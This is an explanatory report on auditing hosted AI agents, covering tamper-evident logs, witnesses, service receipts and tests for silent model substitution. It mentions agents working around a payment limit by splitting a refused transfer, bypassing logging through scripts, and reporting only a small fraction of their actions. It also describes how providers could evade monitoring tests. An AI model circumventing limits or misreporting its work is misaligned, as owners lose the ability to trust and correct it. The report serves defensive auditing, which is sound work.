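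These figures mostly cover edits by a simulated attacker who didn't recompute the later hashes. The chain exposed those edits because the next event still held the old hash. A provider altering its own records would recompute the later hashes too. The closest test to that case was the fork, in which the developers recorded a second, internally valid history. The chain and the Merkle trees missed all ten forks, but comparison with the hashes on the blockchain exposed all ten. When a record keeper controls the whole record, detecting changes therefore depends on hashes stored outside its control.

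The system needs little time or storage per event. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Based on 100 transactions on a test network, the developers project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates. Nearly all the test events were synthetic. The only real agent data were 38 events from five coding tasks, which the developers used to check the running time.

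Batch size also determines how long a record keeper has to change an entry unnoticed. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds. A batch of ten shortens it to ten seconds and costs about $23 per 100,000 events. The invoice agent may record only 20 events a day and would take five days to fill a batch of 100, so a slow agent should anchor at fixed time intervals. An operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone would have to watch for late anchors.

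*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packages a whole agent run into one file, signs it, gets a timestamp for it from an outside authority and enters it in a Merkle log. The chains above have a weakness in that they rely on the record keeper's clock for the time in each entry. An outside timestamp proves that the record existed by a certain moment, so nobody can write a record on Friday and claim it was written on Tuesday.

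In tests, the software rejected records with a changed field, a missing seal or an altered timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili makes no claim about other kinds of tampering. He acknowledges the most important gap: someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. He designed the files so that a stranger could check them with standard tools, without installing NovaFabric, but no independent party has yet tried.

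He also read the documentation of eleven tools that developers use to trace what their agents do, including LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog. In June 2026, none of them offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored traces. Amazon's cloud has signed digests for its log of API calls, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that these don't cover what an agent's model read and wrote.

### What would a stranger need to check a record?

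If every provider uses its own format, the merchant's lawyer needs a different checking program for each. Several people have proposed common formats through the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Three of the 2026 proposals differ considerably in what they require of an outsider who wants to check a record.

| Proposal | What the stranger needs | What can still get past the check |
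|---|---|---|
| Sahu's action receipts | The records, and the signer's public key from an independent source | A rewrite by the key holder; removal of the newest entries |
| Stone's AIVS | One file, and a computer with the Python language | Changed inputs and outputs; a forgery signed with the forger's own key |
| Emirdag's profile | The record, the previous hash or a custodian's receipt, and the signer's public key | A forgery that the signer and the custodian make together |

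Each signed receipt includes a hash of the previous line exactly as the signer wrote it, so two programs can't disagree about field order when they check the links. Sahu wants the check to work without a network connection or any outside service, because some organisations keep their systems offline. The format therefore has no built-in witness, and Sahu says that anyone who needs to detect whether the end of a record has been cut off must add an outside anchor.

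*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) makes checking easier still by putting the log, the public key and a short program that checks them in one file. But the hash of each entry covers only seven fields: the entry number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Stone deliberately leaves out the action's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. This would be a serious defect for the invoice agent, because the account number is an input to the payment tool. Someone could replace it in the log and the check would still pass.

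The public key and checking program included in the file also need care, because a forger can supply their own key or a program that always reports success. Stone provides a separate copy of the checker for organisations that don't allow staff to run bundled programs, and a sceptical lawyer should use that copy too.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, builds the witness into the format. SCITT is an IETF design for transparency logs. An independent custodian with no stake in the agent's behaviour holds the chain and issues a signed receipt for each record it accepts. A stranger then checks four things:

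1. The hash of the content matches the one in the record's header.
2. The chain hash follows from that content hash, the previous chain hash, the time and the agent's identity.
3. The signature is valid.
4. The record's number is one higher than the number before it.

The custodian must reject a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture. This limits the time for tampering to five minutes only if the capture time is accurate, and that time comes from the same software that captures the action. In Emirdag's scheme, the organisation that deploys the agent signs the records. With a hosted agent, that would be the furniture maker, which learns of the agent's actions only from the provider's reports, so its signature would show only what the provider told it.

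*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) combines the two approaches. A stranger can check its receipts offline, and the signer can also enter them in a transparency log.

These proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after at most six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Stone's draft, an individual submission, expires on 8 March 2027, and Sahu's expires on 17 February 2027. Emirdag's was last updated in April 2026 and has a stated expiry date of 15 October 2026. The IETF's tracker lists it as an individual document and doesn't list any part of the organisation as having taken it up for publication. Sahu lists seven other drafts for similar records, so an outsider can't yet count on one checker working for every agent.

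### What do published hashes give away?

The furniture maker doesn't want strangers to read its payments through witnesses or public logs. Publishing a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself mostly prevents this, because nobody can calculate the entry from the hash, but people can still guess it. If a record contains the plain hash of a UK bank account number, anyone who sees the record can hash possible numbers until one matches. Account numbers have eight digits, so there are 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. Amounts, dates and yes-or-no answers are even easier to guess.

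Some of the formats don't solve this problem. When software removes a sensitive value under Emirdag's scheme, the record keeps a SHA-256 hash of the original, and the format has no field for anything that would make the value harder to guess. Sahu advises signers to record hashes in place of sensitive content, which protects a long contract but not an account number. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event, but it computes the hash before encrypting, so someone who obtains the event's record can still test guesses against the hash. The single root on the blockchain is much safer because someone would have to guess everything in the batch correctly.

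The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the program adds before hashing:

published hash = H(salt, account number)

The furniture maker keeps the salt private, so a guesser has to find both the account number and the salt. A salt of 128 random bits creates far too many combinations to try. To prove the number in court, the furniture maker hands over the number and its salt, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Each value needs its own salt. Otherwise, two payments to the same account would have the same hash, and revealing one salt would expose the other values to guessing. If the furniture maker loses the salt, it can no longer prove what the hash stood for.

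Encryption can limit how much an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an operator can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. But they derive all the keys in a batch from a single batch key, so a court that obtained that key could read the whole batch.

Salts and encryption don't hide how often an agent acts. Emirdag points out that record numbers and times reveal this even to someone who can't read the entries, and recommends restricting access to them as strictly as to the content. A witness's deposits include the length of the record, so a competitor who could read them could count the furniture maker's transactions week by week. Publishing one root a day, however many payments the agent makes, would hide the count from the public, but it would give the record keeper a full day in which to change an entry.

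## How can anyone tell whether actions are missing from the record?

When a retry paid the timber merchant twice one Friday, the agent's record showed only one payment. Even if a witness stored the latest hash that evening, every later check against that hash would pass, because nobody hashed the second payment.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and witnesses can't reveal whether an agent took an action that was never logged. Suppose the claim is that the agent paid each invoice only once. It may have done so, or it may have paid one invoice twice and logged only one of the payments. The log, its signatures and the witness's hash are identical in both cases, so any method that reads only these must give the same verdict for both. "True" would be wrong in the second case and "false" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is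 that this evidence isn't enough to tell.

A single payment found in an outside source's records can refute the claim. To confirm the claim, a checker needs a source that would have caught every such payment.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues that fits this argument. In *Hearsay* (2026), they planted 28 omissions and invented entries in the logs that agent harnesses keep about themselves. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

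### Which actions need an entry?

In computer security, nonrepudiation means that a party can't later deny having acted. Keita and Homan extend the term to agents. Their definition starts with a rule D that selects the kinds of action that need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launch of subagents. A system provides agent nonrepudiation if the following holds for every action x that the agent executed:

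if D(x) = 1, the record contains an entry that binds together the agent that performed x, the content of x and its position in the session

The content means the inputs and outputs as the recording software observed them. After the session, nobody, including the agent's operator, should be able to deny or change any of the three without a checker rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

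A hash chain can link entries together, but it can't ensure that every action gets an entry. K-Veritas, Keita and Homan's tool, places a recording hook where the agent calls its tools, and the hook writes an entry before it lets the action go ahead. If the action is a payment, the bank hasn't replied yet, so the result has to be added afterwards. If the machine fails in between, the record contains a payment entry without a result, and the bookkeeper has to ask the bank what happened. That is still better than a payment with no entry, because then nobody would know to ask.

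The guarantee covers only the actions included in D. Suppose D covers tool calls but not network traffic, and the agent writes a script that contacts the bank directly. The record shows that the agent ran a script but has no entry for the payment, even though it is complete with respect to D. An operator could also narrow D after an awkward incident. To prevent this, the K-Veritas signing service signs D at the start of each session.

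The record should include failed attempts too. Suppose the payment tool refuses a transfer of £8,150 because the limit is £5,000, and the agent then sends two payments of £4,075. A list of successful payments would show two ordinary transfers, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent was working around the limit. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent rewrites a blocked email and tries again.

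_The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026), an Internet-Draft for signed action records, requires entries for actions that failed, timed out or were blocked by a rule or person. It also requires software to report any failure to record an action, because a dropped entry later looks the same as an action that never happened.

### Inside the agent, at a gateway or at the receiver

| Recording point | Who could leave out an entry | What could bypass it |
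|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent, in its harness | The provider, or an intruder who controls the harness | Any code that acts without calling the logging step, such as a retry |
| At a gateway that all traffic must cross | Whoever runs the gateway | Any other route out, such as a second set of bank credentials |
| At the service that receives the action | That service | Actions at services that keep no such record, and actions that never leave the provider's systems |

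Recording inside the agent gives the most detail, including the instructions and tool results the model read. It can also stop the model from inventing actions. In Abhinaba Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime carries out each tool call and signs a receipt with a key the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a search it never ran. But the provider of a cloud agent controls the runtime, so the provider could sign false receipts or omit receipts for real calls.

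The agent's own summary is a much poorer source. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions, so an owner who reads only the summary would miss most of them. Some omissions are expected because a summary has to be shorter than a log, and the median session had 59 actions.

A gateway is harder to avoid, because a harness has to call a model to get anything done. In the *Hearsay* system, a separate process outside the harness's control logs every request to the model and every reply. Software then compares this log with the harness's own record, because giving readers the outside log did not make them better at answering questions about the run. Items found only in the outside log are omissions, and items found only in the harness's record are inventions or rewrites.

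A log of model traffic alone would still miss the furniture maker's double payment, because the harness repeated the request without asking the model again. If one company supplies the model, the harness and the machines, the owner also has nowhere to put an independent log of the traffic between them.

The owner can put a gateway in front of the bank instead. The furniture maker could run a small payment server that holds the only copy of the bank credentials, and give the agent a tool that sends requests to this server. As long as the credentials don't leak, the agent has no other route to the account, and the server records every attempt, including retries, in a log that the provider can't edit. This is unlikely to slow the agent much, since Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before they run and writing tamper-evident records. But the timber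 merchant would still have to trust the furniture maker's log.

The bank knows most directly which payments it received, and it doesn't depend on the agent to report them. Zhao recommends that standards require a named second record keeper, such as a gateway, for every type of consequential action, and regular comparison of the two records.

### How Notarized Agents works

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services sign receipts for the requests they receive from agents. His protocol, Sello, would work as follows for the furniture maker:

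1. The agent gets an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that it shows to services. The token contains the furniture maker's public encryption key.
2. The agent sends the bank a payment request with the token. The bank checks the token issuer's signature and reads the furniture maker's public key from the token.
3. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt with the furniture maker's public key and signs the result with its own private key.
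5. The bank submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
6. The furniture maker computes the token's hash and asks the log for all receipts that carry it. It checks each inclusion proof and signature, then decrypts the receipts with its private key.

The provider can't forge a receipt because it lacks the bank's signing key, and it can't read one because it lacks the furniture maker's decryption key. Swapping in a different encryption key would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token. These protections depend on someone other than the provider issuing the tokens. A provider that issued them itself could create an extra token containing its own key, and the furniture maker would not find the resulting receipts or be able to read them.

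The receipt holds only hashes of the request and reply, so even the owner can't read the amount or the account number from it. The furniture maker needs its own copy of a payment request to confirm that it matches the hash. Strangers can't decrypt anything, but they can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, so they could count the agent's dealings with the bank.

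If the bank doesn't take part, it issues no receipt, and an empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or using services that don't issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and admits that services have no reason to join yet. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could make settlement depend on them, or that customers could pay more for services that issue them. For payments, a bank statement already provides some of the same evidence. Missing actions are harder to detect when a service sends its customers no statement, as with a database that an agent searches.

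A bank that colludes with the provider could sign a receipt for a payment that never happened, or leave out a real one. To guard against this, Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. If a genuine order would involve both the bank and a delivery company, a bank receipt without a delivery receipt looks suspicious. He describes this comparison as an extra safeguard and offers no proof that it works. It fails if every service involved colludes.

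An honest bank could also lose a receipt. It pays first and writes the receipt afterwards, and Figuera suggests submitting receipts to the log in the background to avoid delays. A crash after the payment but before these steps finish could leave the payment without a receipt.

The log's operator can also leave out receipts. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the operator returned every matching receipt. If the operator returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, all ten still pass the check. To guard against this, an owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the first version of Sello doesn't include this.

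Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple laptop. In runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt was 467 bytes. At the speed he measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These tests used a mock log inside the same program, with no real services, network or attackers. They show that the computation required is no obstacle, but the security claims rest on Figuera's informal analysis. He also compared Sello with seven related projects and concluded that none combined all of its features. He seems a little harsh on one of them, Signet, giving it no credit in his table for signing by the receiving service, although he describes its servers as signing their responses with their own keys.

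### Recording on the owner's own machine

*Right to History* describes a recording system for agents that run on a personal computer. Jing Zhang built PunkGo, the only program that can write to the agent's log. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough of its action budget left. PunkGo then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. In a test with 20 actions, it logged the 15 that were allowed and rejected the five that exceeded the agent's permissions. The rejected actions left no entry, so an owner couldn't tell from the log that the agent had attempted them.

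Zhang's completeness guarantee covers only actions that the agent submits and that pass both checks. The agent runs each command itself, then reports the input and output to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not whether it is true. If the agent runs a command and doesn't report it, the record won't show it. Preventing this would require a sandbox whose only exit is through the recorder, and Zhang leaves the sandbox to whoever runs the agent.

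The guarantee also assumes that no attacker has root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer. Someone with root access could stop PunkGo, edit the stored events and rebuild the tree so that every proof worked again. The owner of a personal computer normally has this control, while on a cloud server the provider has it. If the furniture maker's provider ran PunkGo, it could switch the program off while the agent made a payment and then restart the program, and no witness would notice the missing entry. Zhang proposes running PunkGo inside protected hardware to deal with such attackers, but hasn't built that version.

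### The bank has 41 receipts and the agent's record shows 40 payments

Suppose the bank does sign receipts. At the end of October, the furniture maker finds 41 receipts under its agent's token, but the agent's record lists 40 payments for the month. All the signatures are valid and the record's hash chain is intact.

The bookkeeper first has to check that the two numbers count the same thing. A Sello receipt can record a refused or failed request, so one of the 41 may not be a payment. A payment just before midnight on 31 October might fall in different months on the bank's clock and the provider's. The bank might also have issued two receipts for one payment. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signer, token, type of action and hashes, and times within the same second. That rule could merge two real payments if the bank gave identical replies to both within a second.

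If all 41 receipts stand for separate, successful payments, the agent's record is incomplete. Let m be the number of receipts without a matching entry, and f the number of entries without a matching receipt. The matched pairs are the same on both sides, so

41 − m = 40 − f, and therefore m − f = 1

At least one payment is missing from the record, but there could be more, because three missing payments and two invented ones would also give totals of 41 and 40. The bookkeeper therefore has to match individual payments in both directions, as Zhao advises, instead of comparing totals. She hashes each payment request in the agent's record and looks for the same hash among the receipts. This works only if the record contains the exact request, in the format that the bank hashed.

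Suppose 40 pairs match and one receipt is left over. It has the same request hash as the timber merchant's payment but is timed 20 seconds later. The bank statement confirms a second transfer of £3,150. Nian and colleagues measure coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, which here is 40 out of 41, or about 98%. Nobody could have calculated this from the agent's record alone, because the total of 41 comes from the bank.

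The receipt shows that the bank accepted a payment under the agent's token. It doesn't show who sent the request or why the entry is missing. Several explanations remain:

- The harness repeated the request without logging it. The timing and the identical hash point this way, and the provider's network logs might confirm it.
- The agent paid through a script that bypassed the logging step. A record of the commands that ran in the sandbox could show this.
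- The harness logged the payment, and someone removed the entry before a witness received a hash that covered it. An earlier export of the record might still contain the entry.
- Someone else used the token, such as an intruder or an employee of the provider. The bank may know which machine sent the request.

Zhao gives an invented example of the same difficulty. A firm's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. A person could have used the same account, so Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth email until another record identifies the sender.

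The merchant can return the extra £3,150 before anyone knows why the entry is missing. The furniture maker needs to know why before it can blame the provider, since either a bug or a cover-up could explain the missing entry. If all 41 payments had matched, the record would have been complete for successful payments made through this bank with this token. A payment from another account, or with a token that the furniture maker didn't know about, would appear in neither list.

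## Can an owner tell whether the model has been changed?

The bank's receipts can't show which model processed an invoice, and the provider can change the model without changing its name. An owner without access to the provider's machines can still send requests and look for changes in the responses, which researchers call black-box testing.

Five things can change behind a fixed name:

- The weights. The provider may train the model further (fine-tuning) or install a different version.
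- The numerical precision. Storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization) makes a model cheaper to run, but can make its answers worse.
- Hidden instructions. The provider can add text that the model reads before the owner's own. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's model Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
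- The sampling settings. These control how the model chooses among the possible next words.
- The routing. Some requests may go to another model, like the smaller one that misread £3,150 as £8,150.

### Changes that providers have documented

Some changes are accidental. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One could put Thai characters into an English answer, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

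Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders can't check. The episode shows that a provider can take weeks to notice a fault in its own service.

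Other changes affect only the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its agent products in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. In one later test, that instruction lowered performance by 3%. The API was unaffected, so an owner who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

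A provider may also weaken a model on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at helping people develop competing frontier models. According to the original system card, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the safeguard would not be visible to the user and could work by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning part of the model. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. By 11 June, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it had replaced the safeguard with a switch to an Opus model.

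The API now reports such switches. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response names the model that produced it, and later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. But a switch can be easy to miss in an agent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that outside testers using Claude Code had to search separate log entries to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that requests resembling cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the chosen model. A company statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests that OpenAI was still only planning to notify users of this at the time.

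### Why different answers are weak evidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It usually chooses each token at random, picking more likely ones more often, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

Suppose the unchanged model reads a smudged digit as a 3 in 80% of attempts. On Friday, the furniture maker shows the model the digit ten times, and it answers 3 six times. The unchanged model would answer 3 six times or fewer in about 12% of such tests, so this result doesn't establish that the model has changed.

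A tester can set a statistical test's false-alarm rate in advance. The tester first measures how much batches of answers from the same model differ from one another. If the alarm is then set at a level that only 5% of those differences exceed, the false-alarm rate is 5%. Raising the level reduces false alarms but also lowers the test's power, which is the share of real changes it detects.

Frequent testing needs a lower false-alarm rate. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 5% rate would produce about 438 false alarms.

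### How log-probability tracking works

Before it picks a token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the highest of these probabilities with the answer, as logarithms. They contain much more information than the chosen token alone, and Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes cheaply:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token back.
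2. Save the log probabilities that the service returns, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens.
3. Repeat the request several times to get a first set of results, and do the same later to get a second set.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set.
5. For each token, take the size of the difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.

In symbols, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and there are n tokens, then

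S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Monday's average | Friday's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.40 | −1.31 | 0.09 |
| "You" | −2.90 | −2.60 | 0.30 |

S is (0.12 + 0.09 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.17. A value of 0.17 alone doesn't show that anything changed, because log probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next. The provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and the batch affects the arithmetic. The provider may also run successive requests on different chips.

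To find out whether 0.17 is unusual, the program mixes Monday's and Friday's results, splits them at random into two equal groups and computes S again. It does this many times. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which day a result came from, so many random splits should give an S of 0.17 or more. If fewer than 5% do, the tester concludes that something changed.

### The TinyChange results

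Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change their method could detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in all, by fine-tuning the models, removing weights or adding random noise to them. They then compared log-probability tracking with two methods that look only at the answers:

| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
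|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The detection score is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges for the first two methods overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the evidence for a lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better overall detection.

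The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while MMLU-ALG needed about 6% to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less. The models tested had at most 8 billion weights, so these results don't show how sensitive the method is on the largest commercial models.

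Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The live test was deliberately much less sensitive than the laboratory one, to avoid constant false alarms. It raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It would have missed the invented change of 0.17, and might have missed a single step of fine-tuning.

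Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The test also compares a service only with its own past behavior. If the furniture maker's provider had used the smaller model from the first day, the log probabilities would have stayed steady and the test would not have raised an alarm.

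### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If it picks 5% of them at random, the probability that n audited answers include at least one substitute is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 10 answers, the probability is about 40%. With 59, it is just over 95%.

This calculation assumes that the provider makes a new random choice for each request. In Anthropic's 2025 fault, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. If a fault affects every answer in 5% of conversations, 59 answers from one conversation have only a 5% chance of revealing it. An auditor therefore has to spread the requests over many conversations.

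Having a substituted answer in the sample is also different from recognising it, since "£3,150" looks the same whichever model wrote it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to find a minority of substituted answers from their text alone. Their method works like this:

1. The auditor runs a separate copy of the named model and calculates how improbable that copy finds each token of the answer. This is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability.
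2. For each answer, the auditor compares the total surprisal with what the model would expect from its own writing:

   z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer with a high z is unusual for that model.
3. The auditor adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, until the z values for the whole batch sum to roughly zero. An honest provider's settings mostly shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect. Answers from another model tend to remain unusual.
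4. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings. For each combination, they find the number of unusual-looking answers that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and they use the highest of these numbers. In the main tests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. If a provider substitutes 5% of 200 answers, about ten come from the other model. With a threshold of 5, at least six of the 200 answers must look unusual for the auditor to flag the batch.

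Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. They tested for false alarms on 26 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it that they classed as honest, and the highest rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. They based this classification on providers' own descriptions and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so an endpoint classed as honest could still have been serving a different model without disclosing it.

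For the power tests, they mixed answers from other models into answers from their own copy of the named model. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in batches of 200 answers of up to 400 tokens each:

| Substitute model | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
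| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

API-TAIL is good at detecting a model from another family but much worse at detecting the previous release of the same model. Doubling the batch to 400 answers raised detection of the outside provider's version from 69% to 93% when that version made up 10% of the answers. The larger batch didn't help with the version from the developer's platform. Both hosts were serving the same release, so the settings a model runs with probably matter a lot here.

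An audit of 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. In a comparison using short answers, two earlier methods detected none of the 10% substitutions when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods themselves, so the methods' original developers might have got better results.

### Where the tests stop working

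Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found them at 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

API-TAIL doesn't need log probabilities from the provider, but it does need the model's weights. An owner can download those for Qwen or Gemma, but not for the commercial models behind Claude or ChatGPT. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need weights because it compares a reseller with the model's official API, using questions near the limits of what the model knows. The test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but 16 comparisons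 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. The test also can't show that the official service is running the right model, because it uses that service as the reference.

A dishonest provider could recognise the test requests and use the genuine model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to evade an audit. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such cheating could create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but it doesn't make the test harder to evade.

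Test requests that look like normal use give better protection. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send ordinary prompts and check where each answer ranks among answers from a local copy of the genuine model. API-TAIL's test prompts also include real conversations. A furniture maker could go further and use old invoices with the names and account numbers changed, which the provider would struggle to tell from the agent's real work.

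Harmless changes can also trigger these tests. Chauvin and colleagues found one suspected change where the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial update to the software that splits text into tokens. API-TAIL flagged one Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The provider openly adds its own instructions, which changed how the model ran without substituting a different model.

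The result also depends on which settings the test counts as honest. Some providers use penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left these out of the calibration for short answers, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. Reduced precision is harder to classify. On short answers, the test rarely flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights, but on long answers it flagged five such Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits. Four of the five also ignored the temperature setting, so reduced precision may not explain all of these flags. The owner's grounds for complaint also depend on whether the provider promised a particular precision.

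### Testing an agent whose requests keep changing

Log-probability tracking needs the same request every time, but a working agent's input keeps changing as it reads new invoices and tool results. The furniture maker could send its hourly test request, "x", to the same named model through the ordinary API, if the service returns log probabilities. If the test detected a change, the company would have good reason to rerun the agent on old invoices with known answers. But the test requests bypass the hosted agent's harness, so they would miss changes like those that affected Claude Code in spring 2026. The test requests may also go to different servers from the agent's own requests.

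API-TAIL suits changing requests better, because it compares each answer with the input that led to it. However, it needs the full text the model read, and an owner may not have the provider's base instructions, the encrypted reasoning or the compacted history. Without them, a genuine answer could look improbable. The auditor would also need new thresholds for agents, because Mei and colleagues set theirs using conversations, code and mathematics. Many of an agent's steps would be of little use for detecting a changed model. For example, any competent model would write almost the same tool call to copy an amount and an account number from an invoice.

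Even a correct alarm applies to a batch of answers and doesn't identify which ones came from a different model. If 12 answers out of 200 were unusual, the furniture maker would have reason to suspect substitution, but wouldn't know whether the smaller model had misread the £3,150 invoice. To find out, a checker would have to repeat the reading of the invoice with a trusted copy of the weights or get hardware evidence of which model was loaded at the time.

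## Can an agent's run be repeated and checked?

Re-execution means running the same computation again on the recorded inputs and comparing the results. An example is reading the £3,150 invoice again with a trusted copy of the named model. This works only if someone saved the necessary information during the original run.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service from the company EigenLabs that, for a single request to a model, fixes the model's identity, the software package, the type of graphics chip (GPU), the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and the random seed. Repeating an agent's run requires fixing more than these details, because the harness and the tools also affect what happens.

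| What to save | Why a repeat needs it | Who has it when the agent is hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Another version may answer differently | The model's maker or host |
| Harness version and settings | The harness decides what the model reads and when to retry | The provider |
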